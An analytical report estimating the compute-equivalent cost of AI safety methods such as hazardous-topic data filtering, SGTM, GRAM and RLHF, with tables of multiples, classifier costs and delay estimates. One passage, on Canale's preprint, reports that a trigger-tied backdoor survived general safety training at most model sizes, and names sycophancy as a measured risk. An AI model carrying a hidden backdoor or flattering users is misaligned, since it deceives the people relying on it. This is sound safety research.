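SGTM is attractive because it tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved part of the model specialises in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic mostly adjusts the same part. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. If an ordinary filter had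 missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

### How much of the target disappears

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and compared their loss on medical papers with that of models trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model, they report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. The reciprocals of these figures give m values of about 0.00014 and 0.03. Both methods worked better in larger models.

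The 7,000-fold estimate is much less certain than the 30-fold one. The largest model used nearly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so matching it to a baseline model with one 7,000th of its compute means extrapolating the baseline curve well below the smallest model (calculated here). Loss may also understate the filtered model's medical knowledge. Token filtering never trains a model to predict medical words, so the model may give them almost no probability even when it has some information about the answer.

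Rathi and Radford recognised that measuring loss favours loss masking, so they also gave their largest models multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, which confirms that they lacked the knowledge. But document filtering and token filtering led to nearly the same scores on these exams, so the scores can't show whether the true factor is closer to 30 or 7,000.

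Shilov and colleagues reduced the problem with loss by calibrating each model after training, which corrects for tokens it has merely learned to avoid. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and compared SGTM with two document filters. The weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

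The penalties in the table are theirs, measured against unfiltered models of four sizes, and m is 1 minus the penalty.

| Test articles | SGTM | m | Weak filter | m | Strict filter | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 0.62 | 7% | 0.93 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | 0.95 | −10% | 1.10 | −15% | 1.15 |

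The multiples for biology are far higher than the 0.00014 for medicine, partly because the test texts differ. Much of a biology article is ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any biology. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test, so their measure is more sensitive to lost medical knowledge.

SGTM's result on biology also lies beyond the baseline curve. The smallest unfiltered model used about 1/56 of the largest one's compute, which corresponds to an m of 0.018 (calculated here). SGTM probably removed more biology than the filters, but the four- or fivefold difference between their multiples depends on extending the curve.

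### The cost to neighbouring subjects

The strict filter lowered m on biology only from 0.05 to 0.04, but it lowered m on medicine, chemistry and the environment from 0.93 to 0.33, leaving a 67% penalty. Most of that loss was deliberate, because the filter also removed the articles on those subjects.

The weak filter's 7% penalty is a real side effect, because the filter left the medical articles in place. The model trained on slightly more of them than before, since training continued for the same number of steps on the remaining text. Without that extra medical text, m would have been about 0.90 instead of 0.93 (calculated here). Removing the biology articles therefore hurt the model on neighbouring subjects about as much as removing a tenth of its training compute.

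SGTM's penalty on these subjects falls between those of the two filters, probably because it tolerates missing labels. A medical article contains some biology, and if the reserved part learns from it, deleting that part also removes some medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues consider this a good compromise because SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects.

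Rathi and Radford used biology as the neighbouring subject. They plot the losses on biology papers and general papers without listing the values, so the direction of the tax is clearer than its size. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects, scientific or not. That suggests an m a little below 1 for biology and close to 1 elsewhere.

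They also compared the two kinds of filter over a range of thresholds, training models with 521 million parameters on text with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. At equal loss on medicine, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, so it damages neighbouring knowledge less for the same amount of removal.

### The filtering dividend

The Wikipedia filters improved performance on culture, geography and history. Shilov and colleagues trained every model with the same amount of compute, so a filtered model trained on other articles during the steps that would have gone to biology.

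The measured gain on general subjects is larger than the amount of extra text predicts. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Replacing it with a proportional mix of everything else gives the model 1/(1 − 0.037), or 1.038, times as much text on each remaining subject. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in this study, 1% more text is equivalent to roughly 1% more compute under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The weak filter should therefore have an m of about 1.04 on general subjects (calculated here), but the published result is 1.10.

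Freed parameters may explain some of the difference, because a model that doesn't have to store biology has more room for other subjects. If the room for each remaining subject also grew by 3.8%, the prediction would rise to 1.038², or about 1.08 (calculated here). This explanation is speculative, and the difference could also be due to chance. With a baseline exponent between 0.05 and 0.15, a difference in loss of only 0.3% to 0.8% would produce the gap between 1.04 and 1.10 (calculated here), and the losses are averages over three training runs.

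Extra text alone would explain the strict filter's m of 1.15 if the filter removed 13% of the tokens (calculated here). Shilov and colleagues don't report how much of the data the three additional subjects make up, so this can't be checked.

The dividend may also be smaller outside the subjects Shilov and colleagues tested. Their general test leaves out physics, mathematics, computing and engineering, which probably benefit more from scientific text than history does. The dividend is also smaller when less text is removed, and they think 4% is more than the share of hazardous text in real training data. If a filter removed 0.5% of the tokens, the extra text would give an m of about 1.005 (calculated here), which most experiments could not distinguish from 1.

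Token filtering shouldn't produce this gain, because masked tokens and placeholders still take up space in the training text. Document filtering should, because new documents can replace the ones it removes. With Rathi and Radford's figures, this replacement would give the model about 10% more non-medical text, even though half of what the filter discarded was not medical. That estimate was calculated here and assumes that flagged documents are of average length. A developer with plenty of text might therefore prefer document filtering for its effect on general subjects, even though it does more harm to the model's performance in subjects close to the filtered one.

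SGTM doesn't free up compute either, since the model still trains on the biology articles. Its m on general subjects is 0.95. Deleting 1.7% of the parameters alone would lower m to about 0.98 (calculated here), and the restrictions on which parameters training on each kind of text can update probably account for the rest. Shilov and colleagues call the penalty the computational cost of masking, but it reflects slower learning, not extra operations.

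The two figures reported for SGTM, 5% and 6%, could describe the same result, since an m of 0.946 means 5.4% less compute for the unfiltered model or 5.7% more for SGTM (calculated here).

A developer choosing between SGTM and the weak filter should compare them directly, as well as with the unfiltered model. On general subjects, SGTM's m relative to the weak filter is 0.95/1.10, or 0.86 (calculated here). Choosing SGTM for its tolerance of missing labels therefore means giving up about 14% of effective compute relative to the weak filter, rather than the 5% measured against the unfiltered model.

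In return, one training run with SGTM can produce two models, one with the unwanted knowledge and one without it. The developer could offer the full model to trusted researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. The standard version of SGTM produces a poor full model, because its m on biology is only 0.15 even before the deletion. A looser version, which lets biology text adjust some shared parameters, has an m before the deletion of 0.70 on biology, 0.97 on neighbouring subjects and 1.01 on general ones. After the deletion, its m on biology is 0.12.

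Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later method called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each dangerous topic, so a model with four such groups can run in 16 configurations. It matched data filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removing a topic did not harm general performance. If that holds, GRAM avoids most of SGTM's penalty. The results are preliminary and cover only how well the models predict text.

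### What "no noticeable loss" allows

Studies of larger models usually report that filtering did not visibly harm general abilities. The compute penalty could still be substantial, because benchmark scores are noisy and often rise slowly with compute.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist text. To filter the data, they compiled a list of 6,178 terms linked to hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of these terms made up 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the final-phase text. The strong filter removed all of these documents, while the two-stage filter kept those that a classifier approved, which reduced the share removed in the final phase to 4.96%.

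The average score on two tests of hazardous biology fell from 39.7% to between 29.9% and 31.0%, where guessing would give about 25%. The table gives the scores on general tests, including PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The multiples are based on the same assumption as the conversion of Tice and colleagues' result, that 100 times more compute would add 20 to 30 points to the average.

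| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag | Average | m (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 | |
| Strong | Strong | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Strong | Two-stage | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 | 1.32–1.52 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 | 1.22–1.36 |
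| Two-stage | Strong | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 | 1.03–1.04 |

Nearly all of the 32% to 52% gain implied by the second filtered model's m comes from a 7-point jump on Lambada, the last-word prediction test. Differences between training runs are a more plausible cause of that jump than filtering, since removing some biology text is unlikely to improve last-word prediction so much. Without Lambada, the changes in the average range from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.2, which corresponds to an m between 0.84 and 1.04 (calculated here).

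The extra text should have produced a gain here too. If the flagged documents were of average length, the strong filter gave the model about 9% more unflagged text. An m of 1.09 would add only 0.4 to 0.6 points to the average score (calculated here), which is less than the differences between the four filtered models, so the experiment can't show whether the gain exists.

The MMLU score fell under every filter. It fell most, by 1.7 or 1.8 points, in the two models with the strong filter in the final phase. Some of the drop may come from MMLU's own biology questions. But the final phase also contains much of the specialist text, and the list of terms is imprecise. On one test set, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When the team used the two-stage filter in this phase, it replaced the removed documents with approved scientific ones, and MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Developers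 who want to preserve scientific knowledge should probably filter most carefully near the end of training.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The team found no significant drop on MMLU, on science questions close to the filtered topics, or in predicting prose and code. Mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some filtering thresholds and gains at others. The paper doesn't state the model's size or how much text the filter removed.

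The most that such a result can establish is a lower bound on m. If a drop of up to δ points could go unnoticed, and 100 times more compute adds Δ points to the score, then:

m > 100^(−δ/Δ)

| Drop that could go unnoticed | m is above, if Δ is 20 | m is above, if Δ is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1 point | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 2 points | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All of these bounds are this report's own calculations. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points for each score on the hazardous questions. If the other tests had similar margins, a real drop of about 1 point could be mistaken for chance variation, and the true penalty could be as high as 14% to 21%.

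The prose and code tests do not rule out a penalty of similar size. Chen and colleagues score them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A filtered model with 1% higher perplexity gets a relative score of 0.99, which looks like no change on a graph. But its loss is 0.01 higher, and for a model with a loss of 2.00, the example curves in the section on conversion gave an m of 0.90 or 0.80 for that rise.

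None of this shows that filtering had a penalty of 10% or 20%. The Wikipedia results and the extra text both suggest that m is slightly above 1 for distant subjects. O'Brien and colleagues have released checkpoints of their models, including one of the unfiltered model after 500 billion tokens. Scoring more of these checkpoints on the same benchmarks would replace the assumed slopes with a measured curve, but the differences between training runs would remain.

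### The running cost of classifiers

A classifier needs only a forward pass, a third of the compute per parameter of training on the same text. If a classifier with n parameters reads everything that a model with N parameters trains on, the running cost is:

share of pretraining compute ≈ n / (3N)

Rathi and Radford filtered pretraining data with a classifier built from two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, each with 224 million parameters. For their 1.8-billion-parameter model, scoring the text took about 8% of pretraining compute and training the classifier took another 12%, for a total of about 20%. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same classifier would need about 0.2%, including its own training, which supports Rathi and Radford's claim that filtering adds little compute at scale. All of these percentages are calculated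 here.

O'Brien and colleagues kept filtering to a small share of training compute, even for a fairly small model, because ordinary processors check documents against the list of terms and the classifier runs only on the documents flagged by that check. Filtering used 0.83% of training compute when both training phases used both stages of the filter, and 0.61% when only the final phase did. Their count of training compute includes operations repeated to save memory. The usual formula, 6 × N × D, gives shares of 1.2% and 0.8% (calculated here). About half of the larger total went into generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer doesn't have to repeat for the next model.

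More compute for classification doesn't always improve the filter. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a description of hazardous content, recognised it best in a test on artificial documents, but was too expensive to run on all the text. When they used it to check what a much smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They chose the small classifier on its own.

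Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, each set to filter 20% of tokens. The more accurate ones generally gave a better tradeoff between removing medical knowledge and retaining general knowledge. A classifier's accuracy on the pretraining text seems to matter more than its size.

Shilov and colleagues used existing topic labels from Wikipedia's classification service, so their multiples don't include compute for labelling. A developer applying SGTM to web text would also need a classifier.

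### When text is scarce

The gain from filtering depends on what replaces the removed text. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool, which is the best case. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of their remaining text. Shilov and colleagues may also have repeated text in their Wikipedia study. They describe 3.7 billion tokens of training text, but their settings leave room for 5.1 billion (calculated here), so the runs must have included either repeated articles or padding, the blank tokens that fill up short passages.

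Repeated text is less useful for training than new text, so a developer who has run out of new text should expect a smaller benefit from filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied this situation for filters that select text by quality. The researchers made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

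The filtered versions gave a lower loss when compute was small, but the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five in models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even learned from documents whose words were in random order. Adding twice as much of this scrambled text as real text eventually improved the loss of the 330-million-parameter model.

Filtering may not benefit a large model. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, the model can train on all the available text, so removing a document no longer makes room for a better one. The gain on distant subjects would then shrink, moving m towards 1. If the removed text taught the model something useful about other subjects, m would fall below 1. The Wikipedia results show such an effect for medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the weak filter hurt performance even with replacement text.

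However, a topic filter should do much less damage than the quality filters in this experiment because it removes much less text. The RefinedWeb filter, a standard set of quality rules, kept only 13% of the sample, while the weak Wikipedia filter kept 96%. Even if the missing 4% were as useful for history as any other text, losing it would reduce effective compute by about 4% when the developer has no replacement text (calculated here from the same formula as the dividend).

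Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection will beat the RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current pretraining runs. At the growth rate of 5 times a year reported by Epoch AI, the largest runs would reach that level in just under five years (calculated here). The researchers expect quality filters to remain useful until then whenever compute is the main limit.

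Good text can run short much sooner. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the collection (calculated here). Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found repetition became less valuable after about four passes. A developer in this position who removes biology text repeats everything else slightly more, which helps less than the new articles assumed in the dividend calculation.

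That developer could also fill the gap with pages from the roughly 99% of Common Crawl that DCLM-Baseline leaves out. Results from Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model could learn from these pages, so part of the dividend might remain. Nobody has measured the dividend under these conditions. Researchers could test this directly by training models on a fixed collection with and without a topic filter, increasing the number of passes, and recording how m on the retained domain changes.

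## How to compare, combine and extrapolate the multiples

The table collects the main results of the preceding sections. Where a row covers several capabilities, slashes separate the multiples, which are in the same order as the capabilities. "Assumed slope" means that the baseline curve is an assumption about how quickly scores rise with compute.

| Intervention | Year | Model size | Capability measured | m | Method | Calculated by | Running cost |
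|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.3B | Labellers' preference | Above 132 | Bounding | Here | 3% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 175B | HellaSwag / SQuADv2 / DROP / French to English, all few-shot | 2.4 / 1.1 / 0.29 / 0.09 | Interpolation | Here | 1.8% |
| Helpful-harmless RLHF | 2022 | 52B | Seven benchmarks, zero-shot / few-shot | Above 1 / about 1 | Direction only | Here | At least 0.1% |
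| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 52B | Helpfulness, against a helpful-only model | Below 1 | Direction only | Here | Not calculated |
| Conditional pretraining | 2023 | 124M | GLUE | 0.84–0.92 | Assumed slope | Here | 33% |
| DirectRefusal | 2025 | 32B | GPQA and MATH-500 | Below 0.22 | Bounding | Here | Very small |
| SafeChain | 2025 | 32B | GPQA and MATH-500 | 0.54–0.56 | Interpolation | Here | Very small |
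| Safety training with gradient projection | 2026 | 7B | MMLU | 0.97 | Interpolation | Here | Very small |
| SAVeR² | 2026 | 14B | Five ability tests | 1.04 | Interpolation | Here | Not calculated |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 2026 | 6.9B | Seven benchmarks | 0.40–0.54 at worst | Assumed slope | Here | 1%, without generation |
| Weak Wikipedia filter | 2025 | 254M | Biology / neighbouring / general subjects | 0.05 / 0.93 / 1.10 | Loss matching | Shilov and colleagues | Labels not counted |
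| Strict Wikipedia filter | 2025 | 254M | Same | 0.04 / 0.33 / 1.15 | Loss matching | Shilov and colleagues | Labels not counted |
| SGTM | 2025 | 254M | Same | 0.01 / 0.62 / 0.95 | Loss matching | Shilov and colleagues | Labels not counted |
| Hazardous-biology filters | 2025 | 6.9B | MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag | 0.84–1.04 | Assumed slope | Here | Up to 0.8% |
| Medical token removal | 2026 | 1.8B | Medicine | 0.00014 | Loss matching | Rathi and Radford | 20% |

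The table leaves out Davidson and colleagues' figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT because it depends on a comparison with a model that OpenAI never trained.

### Why there is no single ranking

How the methods rank depends on which capability is measured. The three Wikipedia methods can be compared most directly, because one team tested them on the same articles with models of the same size. The strict filter does best on general subjects, the weak filter does best on neighbouring subjects, and SGTM removes the most biology knowledge, so a developer has to decide which of these matters most before choosing a method.

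An average over the rows would hide this, and it would depend heavily on the type of mean. Even for the four few-shot results of the largest InstructGPT, the arithmetic mean is 0.97, which would mean almost no penalty, while the geometric mean is 0.51, which would mean that RLHF wasted half the compute (both calculated here). Neither figure describes the penalty on any task that someone might give the model. An average would also count successes in the biology and medicine rows as failures, since a low m is the aim there.

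A developer can still average benchmark scores before converting them to compute multiples, with weights that reflect what the model is for. A translation company, for example, would care about the 0.09 for translation and could ignore HellaSwag.

### Comparing methods at the same level of safety

The rows also differ in how much safety each method achieved. SafeChain has a much higher multiple than DirectRefusal, but it left the model giving far more harmful answers. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to train with SafeChain until the model was as safe as the DirectRefusal model, if that is possible, or stop DirectRefusal training early, when its model was only as safe as SafeChain's.

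Canale gives this idea a formal definition in the October 2026 preprint. For each type of risk, such as jailbreaks or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), researchers choose a test and a failure rate they will tolerate. The "alignment burden" is the amount of some resource that a particular method needs to bring a model to that target. Canale proposes three ways to measure it:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search for them turns up
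- the data or compute needed to reach the target
- the capability lost in reaching the target

The last of these is the quantity to compare across methods.

Canale, however, measured the effort needed to reach the target. The preprint models that effort as a power of model size, a × N^α, with a separate exponent for each risk. On Qwen2.5 models, α was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for risky dispositions. At 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much corrective training. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether the effort grows more slowly than model size. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that the experimenter tied to a trigger, was quick to remove when the trigger was known, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes.

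These exponents can be used to project how much compute the alignment step takes, but not how m changes with model size N, because a large model could be easy to correct and still lose a lot of ability. If models of all sizes are pretrained on the same number of tokens, the alignment step's compute as a share of pretraining compute changes as N^(α−1). If tokens grow in proportion to size, it changes as N^(α−2). With the exponent of 0.60 that Canale found for text classifiers, a model ten times larger would have a share 40% as large in the first case and 4% as large in the second (calculated here).

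Such projections underestimate the effort needed for large models if they fit a single power law to the combined effort for several risks in small models. Canale proves that when power laws with different exponents are added, the exponent of the sum rises with model size, because the term with the largest exponent gradually dominates. Suppose two risks need equal effort in a small model and have exponents of 0.5 and 1. The combined exponent is 0.75 at that size but about 0.95 in a model 100 times larger (calculated here).

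### Including the running cost

The multiples in the table count only pretraining compute. To include the alignment step, let f be its compute as a share of pretraining. The treated model then used C × (1 + f) operations in total and performs like an untreated model that used m × C, so the multiple becomes:

m / (1 + f)

This adjustment makes little difference for most rows. The exception among the penalties is conditional pretraining, which needs 33% extra compute, so its upper estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.92/1.33, or 0.69. With the same classifier and a 7-billion-parameter model, f would be 0.006, and the multiple would be 0.91 if m stayed the same (calculated here). The 0.69 is therefore low mostly because the experiment used a very small model.

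A dividend disappears when f reaches m − 1. For example, the weak Wikipedia filter has a multiple of 1.10 on general subjects, so its dividend there would disappear if labelling the articles took 10% as much compute as training.

Some of the compute can also be shared between models. Of the 20% in the table for removing medical tokens, 12 percentage points went into training the classifier. If a developer used that classifier for three such models, each would have an f of 8% + 12%/3 = 12% (calculated here).

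### Multiplying two multiples

Suppose a developer filters the pretraining data, with an m of 0.95, and then applies RLHF, with an m of 0.90. The finished model's m is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, only if both numbers refer to the same capability and the effects are independent, meaning that RLHF reduces a model's effective compute by the same proportion whether or not its pretraining data was filtered.

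The effects could easily overlap. If RLHF makes a model forget some biology and the filter has already kept that biology out, there is less to forget. With complete overlap, the combined multiple would be 0.90, the lower of the two. The effects could also make each other worse, which would put the combined multiple below the 0.855 expected if they were independent. For mild penalties like these, the difference between independence and complete overlap is small, but two penalties of 0.5 combine to 0.25 if they are independent and 0.5 if they overlap completely.

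Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain from several techniques to be well below the product of their separate gains, because multiplying them would soon give an implausibly large total. They found few studies that reported results for techniques both separately and together, and asked for controlled experiments.

Two such experiments now exist for ordinary improvements to pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) started from a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the results for four components predicted a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33. For a longer list of changes, going back to an older design called the LSTM, the predicted factor was 21.7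 and the measured factor was 7.9.

Replacing a modern component with an old one makes a model worse, so this directly tests how penalties combine. Multiplying the individual penalties gives a predicted m of 1/3.55, or 0.28, but the measured value is 0.75. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a modern system than it did among the components it was designed for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the damage.

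The size of the effect is uncertain. The factor of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, but a footnote gives 2.7 from comparing individual training runs. With 2.7, m would be 0.37, much closer to the predicted 0.28. For the longer list, the same change lowers the measured factor from 7.9 to 5.9, which is further from the prediction.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes the other experiment, which combined model designs and data collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer designs alone were equivalent to 1.24 times the compute per year, and newer data alone to 1.51 times. Multiplying these gives 1.87, but the two together gave 1.57. Over six years, that compounds to about 15-fold instead of 44-fold (calculated here).

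The podcast's researchers nonetheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each design and each data collection explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible because adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which benchmark scores often don't.

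Neither experiment involved alignment training, so they give reason to distrust the product but can't be used to correct it. Testing the product for a particular pair of alignment methods takes four models: one untreated, one with each method, and one with both. Without that test, the product is a reasonable first guess for mild penalties. The product is also less certain than either multiple alone. If each multiple could be off by a factor of 1.3 and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 1.45 (calculated here).

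### Extrapolating to larger models

Most of the models in the table are far smaller than current commercial ones. Applying their multiples to a larger model assumes that m stays constant. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the treated and untreated curves would then be the same horizontal distance apart everywhere.

Power laws show what happens when they are not. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−b), with different exponents for the treated and untreated models, the multiple changes with compute:

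m(C₂) = m(C₁) × (C₂ / C₁)^(b_treated / b_untreated − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for the version with older components and 0.067 for an LSTM. The table applies these exponents to a hypothetical alignment method with an m of 0.95 at 10¹⁸ operations. The exponent for the untreated model is always 0.093, and the table's values were calculated for this report.

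| Treated exponent | m at 10¹⁸ | m at 10²⁰ | m at 10²² | m at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.089 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.067 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The middle row matters most for alignment. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gap between 0.093 and 0.089 as negligible, which is reasonable because they are explaining gains of several thousandfold. But over a millionfold increase in compute, the same gap turns a 5% penalty into almost 50%. An alignment method may change the slope less than a change of architecture does, but a study with one model size can't show whether it does.

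The slope could also change in the developer's favour, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's helpful-harmless training when the prompt contained no examples.

Measuring the exponents makes extrapolation less uncertain, but the remaining error can be large. Gundlach and colleagues ran Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated to the compute of 2023, and estimated that modern methods are 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. A developer planning a run 100 times larger than any experiment should at least train treated and untreated models at three sizes and check whether m changes with size.

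### Converting multiples into months

The delays in the first section counted only growth in training compute. To include better methods as well, let g be the factor by which progress multiplies the effect of training each year. Then:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/m) / ln(g)

Several growth rates could serve as g. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a given level of performance takes each year, is far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists an estimate of a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Its own best guess, which includes later training stages, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

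Multiplying the two kinds of growth gives the growth in effective compute, which is the training compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, the same figure as in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. If efficiency grows 10x a year, effective compute grows 50x. The delays below are this report's own calculations.

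| m | Efficiency alone, 3× a year | Effective compute, 15× a year | Effective compute, 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| 0.90 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 days |
| 0.50 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 0.09 | 26 months | 11 months | 7 months |

The first column suits a developer who can't get more chips and has to wait for better methods. If better methods triple effective compute each year, losing 10% of compute sets that developer back a little over a month. The other columns suit a company whose compute is growing along with the frontier.

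If m and g stay constant, so does the delay. With growth of 15 times a year, a company that always accepts a 10% penalty (m = 0.90) stays two weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. Slower growth would lengthen the delay from the same penalty. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, a 10% penalty would equal 6 weeks of compute growth, up from 3.5 weeks at present (calculated here).

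Redwood Research also speculatively links effective compute to human ability. It estimates, partly from the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises performance by about one standard deviation among people in a profession. On that scale, an m of 0.5 would lower a model's performance by about 0.3 standard deviations and an m of 0.9 by about 0.05 (calculated here). Redwood puts huge error bars on its estimate.

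The delays, like the multiples, are specific to a task, so InstructGPT's multiple of 0.09 on translation doesn't mean that the whole model was a year out of date.

### Is effective compute one quantity?

Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the savings from the most important changes vary with the amount of compute. In their reconstruction, 88% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, measured logarithmically, came from two such changes: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues to the balance between model size and training text. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress of a decade might amount to only a 20-fold efficiency gain.

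*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong essay, illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, so the usual measurement would show steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

The measured rate also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. If both figures are correct, "effective compute" has a definite value only for a given reference method and scale.

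Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the same research that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but about every 13 months if compute was fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. A 10% penalty therefore equals about one month of efficiency gains on the first measure and about two on the second (calculated here).

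The main reply comes from Tom Davidson, the lead author of the survey that introduced compute-equivalent gain. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but his argument applies to any use of effective compute. Davidson accepts that scale inflates the measured gains but argues that the bias is probably small in practice, because AI companies are likely to compare each new model with their own methods from no more than a year earlier. Compute grows only a few times over in that period, so a method's advantage can change only a little.

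Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3 times. To remove the bias, the company tests the 2026 methods with the 2025 amount of compute and finds a gain of 2.5 times. With that gain, a 10% penalty would equal 6 weeks of efficiency gains instead of 4.5 (calculated here).

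Gundlach and colleagues' objection holds over long periods, though the reply works for short ones. Over a decade, with an LSTM as the reference, the choice of scale changes the answer by orders of magnitude, while over a single year it may change the answer by a third. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

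Most alignment multiples compare a treated model with an untreated one from the same family and with similar compute, so they don't depend on a history of efficiency gains. The dispute affects them when they are extended to much larger models or converted into months. It also leaves a gap in the evidence on post-training, when most alignment training takes place. Forethought knows of no study that shows how the value of post-training methods changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues leave out instruction fine-tuning and constitutional AI because these make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient.
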